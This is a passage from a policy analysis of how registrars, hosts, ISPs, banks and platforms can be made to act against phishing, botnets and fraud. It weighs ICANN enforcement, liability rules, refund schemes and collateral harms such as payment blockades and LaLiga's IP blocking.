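Formal penalties have been rare. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counts four notices of breach under the new duties by 5 December 2025. A fifth notice, in January, concerned nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud, but it was issued under a different part of the contract. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) shows that ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, mainly for unpaid fees. ICANN received a record 4,420 abuse complaints that month, but nearly 94 percent of all complaints were invalid because they concerned matters outside its contracts.

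ICANN can stop a registrar from selling generic domains by ending its accreditation. It did this to Trustname.com, a "bulletproof" registrar, on 27 August 2026, after months of trying to get it to act on phishing reports, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

A registrar only has to investigate the domain named in a complaint. If a phisher has 50 domains in one account and one is shut down, the other 49 stay in use until somebody reports them. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings, proposes requiring a registrar with evidence against one domain to check others linked to it. A domain whose owner was hacked would not trigger the check. Registrars would not have to compare their customers with those of other registrars, so a phisher with ten domains at each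 of five registrars would lose at most ten at a time.

Such checks would probably find a useful number of domains. Domain Brief describes an ICANN study, published in October 2026, that looked for related domains using only public data, such as shared name servers and registrations a few seconds apart. The study found at least one related domain for 56.4 percent of the reported malicious domains. Registrars might find more because they can also see customer accounts. But a large share of the newly found domains came from one campaign with thousands of computer-generated names, and the method identified only 4.6 percent of domains before the blocklists did.

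The main danger is a false link, for instance between two customers of the same reseller. Commenters broadly supported the proposal but asked for safeguards against acting on weak evidence, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. The final report is due in September 2027, according to the timetable on ICANN's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*.

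### What attracts criminals to a registrar

Registrars could also try to keep criminals from registering domains. Nosyk and colleagues studied what attracts criminals, using 14,474 domains registered for phishing at 31 registrars in 2023 and early 2024. They compared 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, and tested some of these themselves. When the researchers tried to add names such as facebook-login-page to the shopping cart, only two registrars refused.

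Their first model estimates how the number of phishing domains varies with each feature when the others stay the same.

| Feature | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Software can register domains or open accounts automatically | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |

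ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) stresses that these are correlations. The model also does not adjust for how many domains each registrar sells. Large registrars will have more phishing domains, so any feature common among them may seem to attract phishers. Registrars that gave away security certificates had 81 percent fewer phishing domains, which is hard to explain as cause and effect.

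A second model is more informative because it compares the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones, sampled to reflect registrars' market shares. Discounts and restrictions still mattered, but much less. A $10 discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 14 percent, and restrictions lowered them by about 19 percent. Discounts seem to attract criminals only somewhat more than other customers.

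One study found that the speed at which a registrar suspended domains had almost no effect on its number of phishing domains. This is plausible, since a phishing site can collect enough passwords to pay for itself within hours. However, the sample included only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month, so it left out those that the most tolerant registrars never suspended.

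The European Union has focused on identifying domain owners. Article 28 of its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including the owner's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying it. They must also answer lawful requests for the data within 72 hours. According to Nosyk and colleagues, the directive requires a check of at least one contact method. This would change little at most registrars, since 26 of the 31 in the study already sent a confirmation email. Only six checked that a phone number worked. Criminals can also get around these checks with disposable email addresses and temporary phone numbers, but registrars with such checks had less abuse, which suggests that even a small obstacle may help.

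Stricter identity checks do not guarantee low abuse either. ICANN's note on the study compares Denmark's .dk with China's .cn, both of which require such checks. The .dk registry reports little abuse, while .cn is still among the most abused domain endings. The rules that drove spammers out of .cn in 2009 evidently did not keep criminals away permanently.

### McColo and the hosts that ignore complaints

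Cutting off a hosting company can hurt criminals more than suspending their domains if they keep something there that they cannot quickly move. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, rented servers to the operators of several large spam botnets, who used them to send instructions to infected machines. On 11 November 2008, two of the networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, showed them evidence of what it hosted.

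Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost immediately after McColo was disconnected. The infected machines were still online, but many no longer received instructions. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another network, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used that time to direct their machines to new servers. Google, which filtered email for businesses, reported that spam had returned to its earlier volume by late March 2009.

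Spam stayed lower for several months, a much better result than either registrar intervention achieved. But this happened only because several botnets depended on the same host and had poor backup arrangements. Their operators then had strong reasons to fix both weaknesses.

MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch police shut down in 2018, shows how such a business could spread its risk. *Platforms in Everything* (2019), by Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, analyses its seized records. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers they rented from almost 400 hosting companies. If a company cancelled a server after complaints, the merchant could rent another elsewhere. MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million over seven years and kept little of it as profit.

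Each of the 400 hosting companies was easy to replace, so none was a good control point. The marketplace, MaxiDed, was a better one because customers and merchants had to find each other again after it shut down. But MaxiDed was part of the criminal business, so stopping it took a police operation.

Governments have also tried sanctions, which forbid companies under their jurisdiction from doing business with a host. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware gang. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In principle, a sanctioned host loses access to Western data centres, network connections and banks.

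Like Huione, Stark and Aeza continued under other names. Krebs on Security reported in September 2025 that Stark had moved its business to newly named companies, one of them in the Netherlands. In November, the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its infrastructure. Investigators could follow both moves because the hosts kept their blocks of internet addresses. Changing a company's name takes little effort, but a host remains fairly easy to recognise unless it also finds new addresses.

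### Why counting abuse can mislead

The obvious way for authorities to decide which companies to investigate is to count abuse. ICANN chose the registrars for an audit in July 2025 by their concentration of reported abuse, and its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) sets out a plan to select companies for review from a ranking of abuse indicators.

Such rankings can be unfair. In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for servers that control botnets, and a leading Dutch news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals. The Dutch hosting association objected that the country simply had a lot of hosting. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of objection by counting phishing domains at 45,358 hosting providers worldwide in 2015.

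Four measures of a host's size and type of business together explained 84 percent of the variation in abuse counts: how many internet addresses it had, how many of those it used for websites, how many domains it hosted, and what share of the domains were on shared servers. The number of addresses alone explained only 22 percent, so dividing abuse counts by the size of a host's network, as many rankings do, is a poor way to correct for differences between hosts.

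This invented example shows how both a count and a simple rate can mislead. Suppose hosts that rent out dedicated servers typically have 1 phishing site per 10,000 domains, and shared hosts typically have 4, because many customers run weak software on the same machines.

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business | Shared hosting | Dedicated servers |
| Domains | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
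| Phishing sites | 300 | 30 |
| Phishing sites per 10,000 domains | 3 | 3 |
| Typical number for such a host | 400 | 10 |

Host A has ten times as many phishing sites as Host B, but the same number per domain. A has 25 percent fewer phishing sites than is typical for a host of its kind, while B has three times as many as is typical for its own kind. If that difference reflects security, A is the more careful host.

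Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues then looked for other explanations by pairing 105 hosts with others of similar size and business type. Hosts with more popular websites or more sites running WordPress, a common target for attackers, had more phishing. Within a country, hosts that charged more had less phishing. These and similar factors explained 77 percent of the remaining variation within pairs, although missing data reduced this part of the analysis to about 40 pairs.

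The researchers conclude that security effort has only a minor impact on abuse counts. This goes further than the evidence, because they never measured effort. Effort could account for some of the unexplained variation in abuse counts, and it could also affect some of the other factors, since a host that charges more may spend more on security.

The 84 percent figure is also less informative about individual hosts than it seems. The hosts ranged from a few domains to tens of millions, so size would explain most of the variation in almost any count. Hosts of the same size can still differ considerably. By the model's measure of scatter, a host predicted to have 100 phishing domains would typically have about 36 more or fewer, compared with about 10 if the variation were due only to chance. Some of that gap may come from features the model leaves out, but differences in effort could also contribute.

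The finding also applies only to phishing, which in 2015 mostly took place on hacked websites. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues themselves suggest that a few bad hosts might account for most long-lived botnet control servers, as McColo did.

### Finding the poor performers

Adjusted figures can still help identify hosts that do badly. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues propose comparing each host's count with the number their model predicts, which in the example means comparing Host A's 300 phishing sites with the typical 400. Some rates are too high for any adjustment to explain. Korczyński and Noroozian report that at the end of 2016, criminals had registered 51.5 percent of all .science domains, counting only those on one organisation's blacklist.

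Most cases are less clear. The Dutch police asked researchers at Delft which hosts in the Netherlands were the worst. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) ranked them using eight sources of abuse data and three measures of size. Two very similar hosts received clearly different scores, which the researchers attribute to the hosts' security policies and practices. This comparison is more persuasive than one between a very large firm and a small one, although the two hosts may still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

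The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers measured size. Only seven of the 20 worst hosts remained in the worst 20 under each of the three measures. An investigation could sensibly start with those seven, but the exact rank of the others means little.

Noroozian and colleagues also measured how long abusive content stayed online, which depends more on the host's response than on its size. Some hosts had a lot of abuse but removed it quickly. The host with the most abuse for its size was also among the slowest to remove it, and the researchers considered it probably negligent. Even so, they warn that a host that rents out only unmanaged servers may score badly because its customers secure them poorly.

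Neither measure distinguishes careless hosts from criminal ones. Korczyński and Noroozian add that coordinated criminals can manipulate the scores. MaxiDed's merchants rented from hundreds of ordinary companies, so complaints about the merchants' customers would have counted against those companies instead. Only the seized records showed who was behind the servers.

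## How can intermediaries be made to act?

Identifying the worst ISPs or hosts achieves little unless somebody can get them to improve. Governments can make a company pay for harm done through its services, protect it from lawsuits if it cooperates, subsidise its work, or publish its record to embarrass it into improving. All of these put some responsibility on a company that did not commit the crime, so they need a justification.

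### Why hold a company responsible for someone else's crime?

Legal scholars call a party that can prevent other people's misconduct a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such a party liable, as it sometimes does with accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued that ISPs should bear some liability when their customers spread malicious software, whether deliberately or through carelessness. Their main reasons are that the law can't reach the wrongdoer, the ISP is well placed to prevent harm, and ISPs won't arrange this among themselves.

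A delivery driver who injures a pedestrian shows why reach matters. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay, it matters little whether the law holds the driver or the employer liable, because the two can divide the cost in their contract. But if the driver has no money or cannot be identified, an employer who isn't liable can save on safety at the pedestrian's expense. People who write malicious software are likewise hard to trace, and they could never pay for damage that can run into billions of dollars. Lichtman and Posner concede that the claim of being out of reach is weaker for careless customers, who are easy to find. But suing each of them for a small share of the harm would cost more than it recovered.

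Lichtman and Posner suggest that ISPs could prevent harm by looking for unusual traffic, much as banks look for unusual card purchases, and then calling the customer or slowing the connection. They admit they are not experts in the technology. The later Delft trials support them only in part, since quarantine helped but the ISP did not know about most infections. The ability to prevent harm also does not justify liability on its own. A telephone company could catch crank callers by monitoring everyone's calls, but the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would probably be worse than the crank calls.

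Attackers can also route their traffic through countries with weak rules. Lichtman and Posner reply that domestic ISPs could still filter incoming traffic and make their own customers take precautions. They also imagine a group of strict countries that refuses traffic from lax ones until those countries change their laws. Such a boycott would cut off many innocent people, and it would work only if nearly every country took part, because an ISP can't tell which countries a message passed through before it reached the last network.

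ISPs already have contracts to carry one another's traffic, so they could also agree to pay for the harm their customers cause on other networks. Lichtman and Posner think such an agreement would always be out of date, because too many companies would have to renegotiate it as threats changed. Blacklists put some pressure on ISPs to limit this harm, but ISPs left to themselves probably still do less than would be worthwhile for society.

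### What could go wrong with liability

Hamdani worried in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that liability would lead ISPs to exclude too many customers, because ISPs do not receive the full value of what those customers do online. Suppose an ISP earns EUR 50 a year from a customer who exposes it to an average of EUR 60 a year in claims. It will drop the customer even if the connection is worth EUR 500 to the customer and others.

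Lichtman and Posner answer that the ISP could charge this customer more. They think the real difficulty is that shops, friends and advertisers also benefit from the connection but don't help to pay for it. They compare this to a restaurant that brings trade to its neighbours. A city might give the restaurant a tax break but would not exempt it from health inspections. Similarly, a government could subsidise internet access and keep ISPs liable. This is a good answer if the ISP can tell which customers are risky. Otherwise, it has to raise everyone's price or disconnect people on weak evidence.

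Contacting customers about infections need not raise prices much. If 5 percent of customers had an infection each year, and each case took one outgoing call at EUR 16 and one incoming call at EUR 8, the cost would be EUR 1.20 per customer per year. Compensation for the damage that infected machines cause elsewhere could cost far more, so the cost of liability depends heavily on whether the ISP must pay for that damage or only for failing to respond.

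Customers might also take less care if somebody else pays. Lichtman and Posner would therefore reduce compensation for victims who were careless.

Proving fault is a more practical obstacle. A victim would have to show which infected machines caused the loss, which ISPs connected them, and what each ISP should have done. Many victims lose too little to sue. Lichtman and Posner suggest class actions or lawsuits by the government, and would let a victim recover the whole loss from any liable ISP, which could then seek contributions from the others. They would also consider making ISPs prove that they took adequate precautions, since otherwise an ISP might keep fewer records to avoid being caught. These changes would make it easier to sue, but a court would still have to decide which precautions were adequate.

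### A fixed penalty for ignoring a report

Ross Anderson and three co-authors proposed a simpler rule in 2008. As van Eeten and colleagues describe it, an ISP would owe statutory damages if it did not respond promptly to a request to remove an infected machine. The law would set the amount, so nobody would have to prove how much harm the machine did. A court would need to establish only that the ISP received a valid report and failed to act in time.

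The average penalty for ignoring a report would have to exceed what the ISP saves by doing nothing. If dealing with a report costs EUR 24 and reporters claim damages for one in four of the reports an ISP ignores, damages of EUR 80 are too low, because ignoring a report costs only EUR 20 on average. At EUR 120, the average rises to EUR 30, and acting becomes cheaper.

The proposal lets ISPs rely on outsiders to report infections, which helps because outsiders often have better data. But an ISP would have no reason to look for infections nobody had reported. False reports would also be a problem, because disconnecting the customer is the safest response for an ISP that faces a penalty. The rule would need a quick way for customers to challenge a report. Its effect on infections is still a prediction.

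Under American copyright law, fixed damages can reach $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, so infringing fewer than 7,000 songs can lead to damages of $1 billion.

### Immunity for companies that cooperate

Another approach, known as a safe harbour, is to protect a company from liability if it acts against abuse. A badly designed rule can punish the companies that try hardest. In the 1990s, one American court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop that could not be expected to know what was in every book. Another treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with much greater liability, partly because Prodigy deleted some messages. Lichtman and Posner point out that these decisions discouraged companies from removing harmful material.

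Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from much liability for what others post, whether or not they remove anything. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made protection from copyright liability conditional. To qualify, service providers must have a reasonable policy for terminating customers who repeatedly infringe copyright, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Those that store users' material must also generally remove items identified in a valid notice.

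Cox Communications, a large American ISP, lost this protection for a time because it had no reasonable termination policy. Music companies sued it in 2018 for continuing to serve customers they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court held that Cox had not profited directly from the downloads, since it charged a flat monthly fee, but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the downloads by knowingly continuing to serve those customers.

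The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding in March 2026. Seven of the nine justices held that an ISP is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe copyright is not enough. Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, criticise the court's reasoning but consider the decision good on balance, because it replaced confused case law with a fairly workable standard.

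The ruling shows that a safe harbour can influence only a company that would otherwise face liability. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, wrote that ISPs no longer faced "any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so had little reason to keep meeting the safe harbour's conditions. The law firm Perkins Coie predicts in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most service providers will keep meeting them for extra protection. That seems more likely for a company that hosts users' files than for one that only provides internet connections, because the host has more ways to become liable. Cox concerned copyright, so it does not settle who is responsible for infected machines. But a government that wanted to use conditional immunity against botnets would first have to create a liability from which ISPs could be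 exempted.

### Codes, rankings and subsidies

Voluntary codes don't require a new law, and several countries tried them with ISPs. Van Eeten and colleagues describe the Dutch covenant and a code that Australia's largest ISPs were preparing in 2010 under government pressure. The Australian code included contacting infected customers and filtering their connections.

British banks offer a better-documented example. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks somebody into transferring money, for instance by posing as a builder who is owed a deposit. A voluntary code set standards for refunding victims, and by 2022 it covered about 90 percent of relevant transactions. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that code members refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17 percent. The 17 percent figure excludes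 TSB, a bank that stayed outside the code but had its own refund guarantee. Including TSB raises it to 48 percent, so some firms will protect customers without a code or a law.

The code's main weakness was that some firms stayed out, and those firms tended to have the highest fraud rates, both for money their customers sent and for money their accounts received. This difference doesn't show how much the code itself achieved, because firms that already took fraud seriously may have been more likely to join.

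Published rankings are supposed to put pressure on intermediaries by helping customers choose between them and embarrassing the worst performers. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups since October 2023, along with some data on smaller firms that receive a lot of fraud. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that poorly ranked banks lost more customers. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but did not consider them a main reason for investing in fraud prevention.

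This is less encouraging than the Dutch experience, where, according to Korczyński and Noroozian, infection figures got ISPs to subscribe to abuse data. The Dutch ISPs may have responded because they were already cooperating and needed better information. A ranking can show willing companies where they are failing, but a company that doesn't want to act has little reason to spend money on the problem if its customers stay.

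Subsidies directly address the cost of acting. Germany's call centre took over the expensive support work, but an ISP that never contacted its infected customers lost nothing. This may be one reason countries with national anti-botnet centres have mixed results. A subsidy probably works better when it compensates companies for work they are required to do.

### Sharing the cost of fraud between two banks

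Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank normally has five business days to refund the customer, and the receiving bank covers half the cost. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were not careful enough, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.

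Charging the receiving bank was the larger change. A fraudster needs an account to collect the money, and the bank that provides it can watch for suspicious deposits. Before the rule, that bank generally paid nothing when the victim was another bank's customer.

Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, estimates that the value of these scams was 21 percent (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share, 88 percent for the first 18 months, because it excludes claims outside the rule, such as international payments. Banks spent about as much on refunds as before because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

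There was no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments improved the most. The five with the highest rates reduced them by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest reduced theirs by 23 percent at most. Firms with the worst figures in one period tend to improve in the next, because some of those figures were partly bad luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five firms, and the banks said that the rule had prompted or accelerated many of their new controls. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the policy, but the evaluation does not establish that.

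Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The table below shows how much this could matter.

| | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured fraud | 73 |
| Extra costs for banks and other payment firms | 44 to 56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | 18 |
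| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | 39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

Frontier Economics still considers a net benefit likely, because fraud might have grown without the rule. That is reasonable but unproven. The first-year data are also of little use for assessing investment scams, because victims can take 18 months to report them.

The British rule is also a test of whether people become careless when somebody else pays. Banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims for lack of care, and false claims by customers accounted for 0.5 percent of the value. However, some banks said that carelessness was hard to prove. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so people could still become more careless as awareness grows.

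### Australia's wider duty

Many scams reach their victims through companies that pay nothing towards refunds under the British rule. According to figures that Frontier Economics cites, 69 percent of cases and 30 percent of losses begin on online platforms, while calls and texts account for 12 percent of cases and 31 percent of losses. A social media company could prevent a loss by removing a fraudulent advertisement before any bank was involved.

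Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will cover more of this chain. According to the Australian Treasury (2026), the government designated banks, telecommunications companies and key digital platforms as the first sectors in May 2026, and their duties begin on 31 March 2027. They will have to take reasonable steps against scams. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that companies will face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention and that victims will be able to sue for damages.

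Unlike the British rule, the Australian framework generally ties compensation to a company's failure to meet its obligations, according to *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis of the November 2025 proposals by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry body. If a careful customer loses A$20,000 to a scam even though the bank, the telephone company and the platform all did what the law required, the customer might get nothing, whereas a British customer would normally get a refund. If one of the companies did fail, somebody still has to prove which one was at fault.

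The draft rules of May 2026 would avoid this for verified losses below A$3,000 by refunding them without a full investigation. This might help many victims. According to the Australian National Audit Office, Australians reported 494,732 scams and losses of at least A$2.03 billion in 2024, an average of about A$4,100 per report. A few very large losses probably raise that average, so the typical loss may well be below the threshold, although larger losses would account for most of the money.

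The Australian approach puts pressure on more of the companies that could stop a scam, while the British one gives victims a simpler claim and gives banks a clearer financial incentive. Australia will have no results to compare until its duties take effect.

### Contracts and identity checks

A regulator can also have one company supervise others. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must write inspection rights into their contracts with business partners and put pressure on those that break the rules. Card networks already supervise acquiring banks this way, and ICANN does the same with registrars. Contracts can work across borders and without a court. Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system gives private companies unaccountable power.

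Contracts and liability mostly take effect after abuse has occurred. Identity checks are meant to discourage criminals from becoming customers, and to make them easier to trace if they do. At registrars, such checks were associated with less phishing, but may not have been the cause.

Banks have much more experience of such duties. Anti-money-laundering law generally requires them to identify their customers and the ultimate owners of any company that opens an account. They must then monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicious activity to a government agency. A bank can face a large penalty for missing a suspicious payment but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent one, so it has a reason to report too much. Useful reports can then be hard to find among thousands of others. Hamdani feared the same over-caution from ISPs.

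The financial return appears very poor. Ronald Pol, a financial crime researcher, estimated in 2020 that the policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance cost over a hundred times as much as authorities recovered. At those ratios, for every $10,000 criminals earn, authorities recover about $10 and companies spend about $1,000 on compliance.

Defenders of the system can reply that recovering money is only one of its purposes. If bank checks force a gang to pay a professional launderer $2,000 of every $10,000 it earns, crime has become less profitable even though the authorities recovered nothing. Bank records also help police solve other crimes. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, so any estimate of the share recovered is rough. These are good reasons not to treat Pol's ratio as the system's total benefit, but showing that the benefits exceed the cost would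 require an estimate of how much more crime there would be without the checks.

### Which instrument suits which company?

The best choice depends on whether anyone can measure the harm, and on what the company can know before somebody complains.

| Intermediary | Most promising instrument | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that send and receive transfers | Shared liability for refunds | Each fraud has a known victim, a known amount and two known banks |
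| ISPs | Fixed penalty for ignoring a valid report, with some public funding | The harm from one machine is hard to measure, but a failure to respond is not |
| Registrars and hosting providers | Duty to act after notice | They often can't recognise a criminal customer until someone reports the abuse |
| Acquiring banks | Card network contracts | The network can fine or expel a bank in another country |
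| Online platforms and telephone companies | Duty to take reasonable steps | They can stop scams early, but their share of a particular loss is hard to determine |

The evidence is strongest for banks, where Britain has tried both a voluntary code and a legal duty. The suggestion for ISPs is more speculative because its penalty is untested, though there is evidence that quarantine works and that its cost discourages ISPs from using it. Publishing infection rates would cost little and would show whether the penalty was having any effect.

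All five instruments depend on the company wanting to stay in business under its own name. A bulletproof host that can reopen as a new company next week has little to fear from a fine or a ranking. Pressure on such a host has to come through its suppliers, such as the networks that connect it, or from the police.

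## What harm does enforcement through intermediaries do?

A company that can cut off criminals can also cut off any other customer. It often decides on its own evidence and without a hearing. The penalties that make it act against criminals also give it reasons to refuse customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Why companies refuse innocent customers

Suppose a payment company earns $200 a year from a small shop but would pay a fine of $25,000 if the shop turned out to sell counterfeits. The expected fine exceeds the earnings once the chance that the shop sells counterfeits passes 0.8 percent, so the company saves money by refusing a shop that is 99 percent likely to be honest.

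Intermediaries risk criminal investigation as well as fines. *Cloudflare CEO Named Suspect in Spanish Football Rights Case* (Orihuela, 2026) reports that a Spanish court summoned the head of Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects other people's websites, in a criminal investigation of illegal football broadcasts. Prosecutors had filed no charges. An executive would be unlikely to face such a summons for refusing a customer.

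Mistakes become much more common when a company screens all its customers and few are criminals. For example, a hypothetical company with a million customers uses software that flags 95 percent of the criminals and, by mistake, 1 percent of the honest customers.

| | 1 in 1,000 customers is a criminal | 1 in 10 customers is a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals flagged | 950 | 95,000 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,990 | 9,000 |
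| Share of flagged customers who are honest | 91% | 9% |

In the first case, a flagged customer has only about a 9 percent chance of being a criminal. That is far above 0.8 percent, so a company with the payment company's incentives would close all 10,940 accounts. If staff first checked each case, and cleared 90 percent of the honest customers and 5 percent of the criminals, the company would close the accounts of about 1,000 honest customers and 900 criminals.

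False accusations are much less common when the accuser has specific evidence. An investigator who has bought a counterfeit from a shop, as brand owners did before complaining to Visa, rarely accuses an honest shop.

### Lawful sellers and speakers who lose their payments

Banks were the best control point against spam because they were hard to replace, which also makes losing them dangerous for a lawful organisation. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes how payment companies cut off WikiLeaks after it published leaked US military documents. In August 2010, less than a week after Pentagon officials publicly threatened the site, the British payment company Moneybookers closed WikiLeaks' account. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its donations in December. No court had ordered the companies to do this or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. Its founder, Julian Assange,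 said the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

Moneybookers said it had acted because the US government had put WikiLeaks on a watchlist. Companies are ordinarily free to choose their customers, but that freedom is harder to defend when customers have few alternatives. Bridy cites a 2005 estimate that about 80 percent of online transactions used a card, mostly Visa or Mastercard.

A regulator's warning about a whole trade can also lead banks to refuse lawful customers. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. The FDIC, a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchant types that included lawful trades such as gun sales and payday lending, and businesses in these trades complained that banks were closing their accounts. An internal review in 2015 cleared the department's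 lawyers of improperly targeting lawful lenders. But a bank that fears an investigation may drop an entire trade without being told to, because that is cheaper than checking each merchant.

Campaigners can apply similar pressure. The online shop Steam removed some adult games in July 2025 after the Australian group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop handling sales of games that depicted rape and incest. Another shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search without warning their developers. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, but Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand. Payment companies can reasonably object to particular games, but itch.io's response also affected developers whose games nobody had complained about. Those developers had no obvious place to appeal because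 each company said another was responsible.

On 7 August 2025, President Trump ordered US bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" when supervising banks. He also ordered them to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political views, religion or lawful business. The order removes one reason to refuse a lawful customer, but a bank still risks a large penalty for missing a suspicious payment. The order may also discourage some justified closures, since a bank that fears an accusation of political bias could keep a customer it has good reason to suspect.

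### Football matches and unrelated websites

An ISP can block a pirate website by its domain name or by its IP address. Blocking the address also blocks every other site that shares it, and nearly all sites share an address. A study by researchers from Stanford University and Cloudflare found that only 0.2 percent of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves in February 2025, according to Van der Sar's *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*.

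In December 2024, LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Telefónica obtained a court order that requires ISPs to block IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a non-profit that studies internet censorship, measured the effects between January and June 2026. OONI compared connections from volunteers in Spain with connections from Frankfurt. It generally counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while almost all those from Frankfurt succeeded. It then checked which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

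The blocks affected over 550,000 domains, or about 6 percent. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. About 90 percent of the affected domains used Cloudflare, while a single address at the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592. The affected sites included those of the Australian Senate, an Italian court, several branches of Amnesty International and a register for Australians who want to bar themselves from online gambling.

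The number of blocked domains is a poor measure of the harm because it includes the pirate sites themselves and sites that few people in Spain will want to visit during a football match, such as the Australian Senate's. But OONI could test only some addresses, so it probably missed other blocked sites. For matches before May 2026, it relied on later records of which domains used which addresses. Van der Sar adds that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research and that LaLiga disputes the method.

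LaLiga's *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (2025) defends the blocks as targeted and temporary, and puts the annual cost of piracy at EUR 600 to 700 million. The league says 38 percent of this piracy passed through Cloudflare in May 2025 and accuses the company of refusing to cooperate. Other companies, such as Akamai, help the league stop streams without blocking addresses. LaLiga credits this cooperation and its work with other competitions for a 60 percent fall in piracy in the 2024–25 season, but does not explain how it measured the fall.

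OONI's data offer only weak support for the claim that cooperation spares innocent sites. Blocks on Akamai's addresses affected only 25 domains, but Akamai uses many addresses for relatively few domains, so the number would probably be low even without cooperation. Even if Cloudflare is at fault, that doesn't justify its other customers losing their visitors.

Telefónica benefits from the blocks as a broadcaster and carries them out as an ISP. OONI found that it was among the ISPs that applied them most consistently. An ISP that sells football broadcasts has little reason to question whether an address should be blocked, although in November 2026 the blocks also affected the support forum of Telefónica's own brand, Movistar.

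Court challenges to LaLiga's IP blocks have failed so far. In March 2025, the Barcelona court that issued the blocking order rejected requests to annul it from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish security association, according to Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal in November 2026 because it saw no special constitutional significance in the case. The court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). It did not decide whether the blocks are lawful, as Van der Sar notes in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*.

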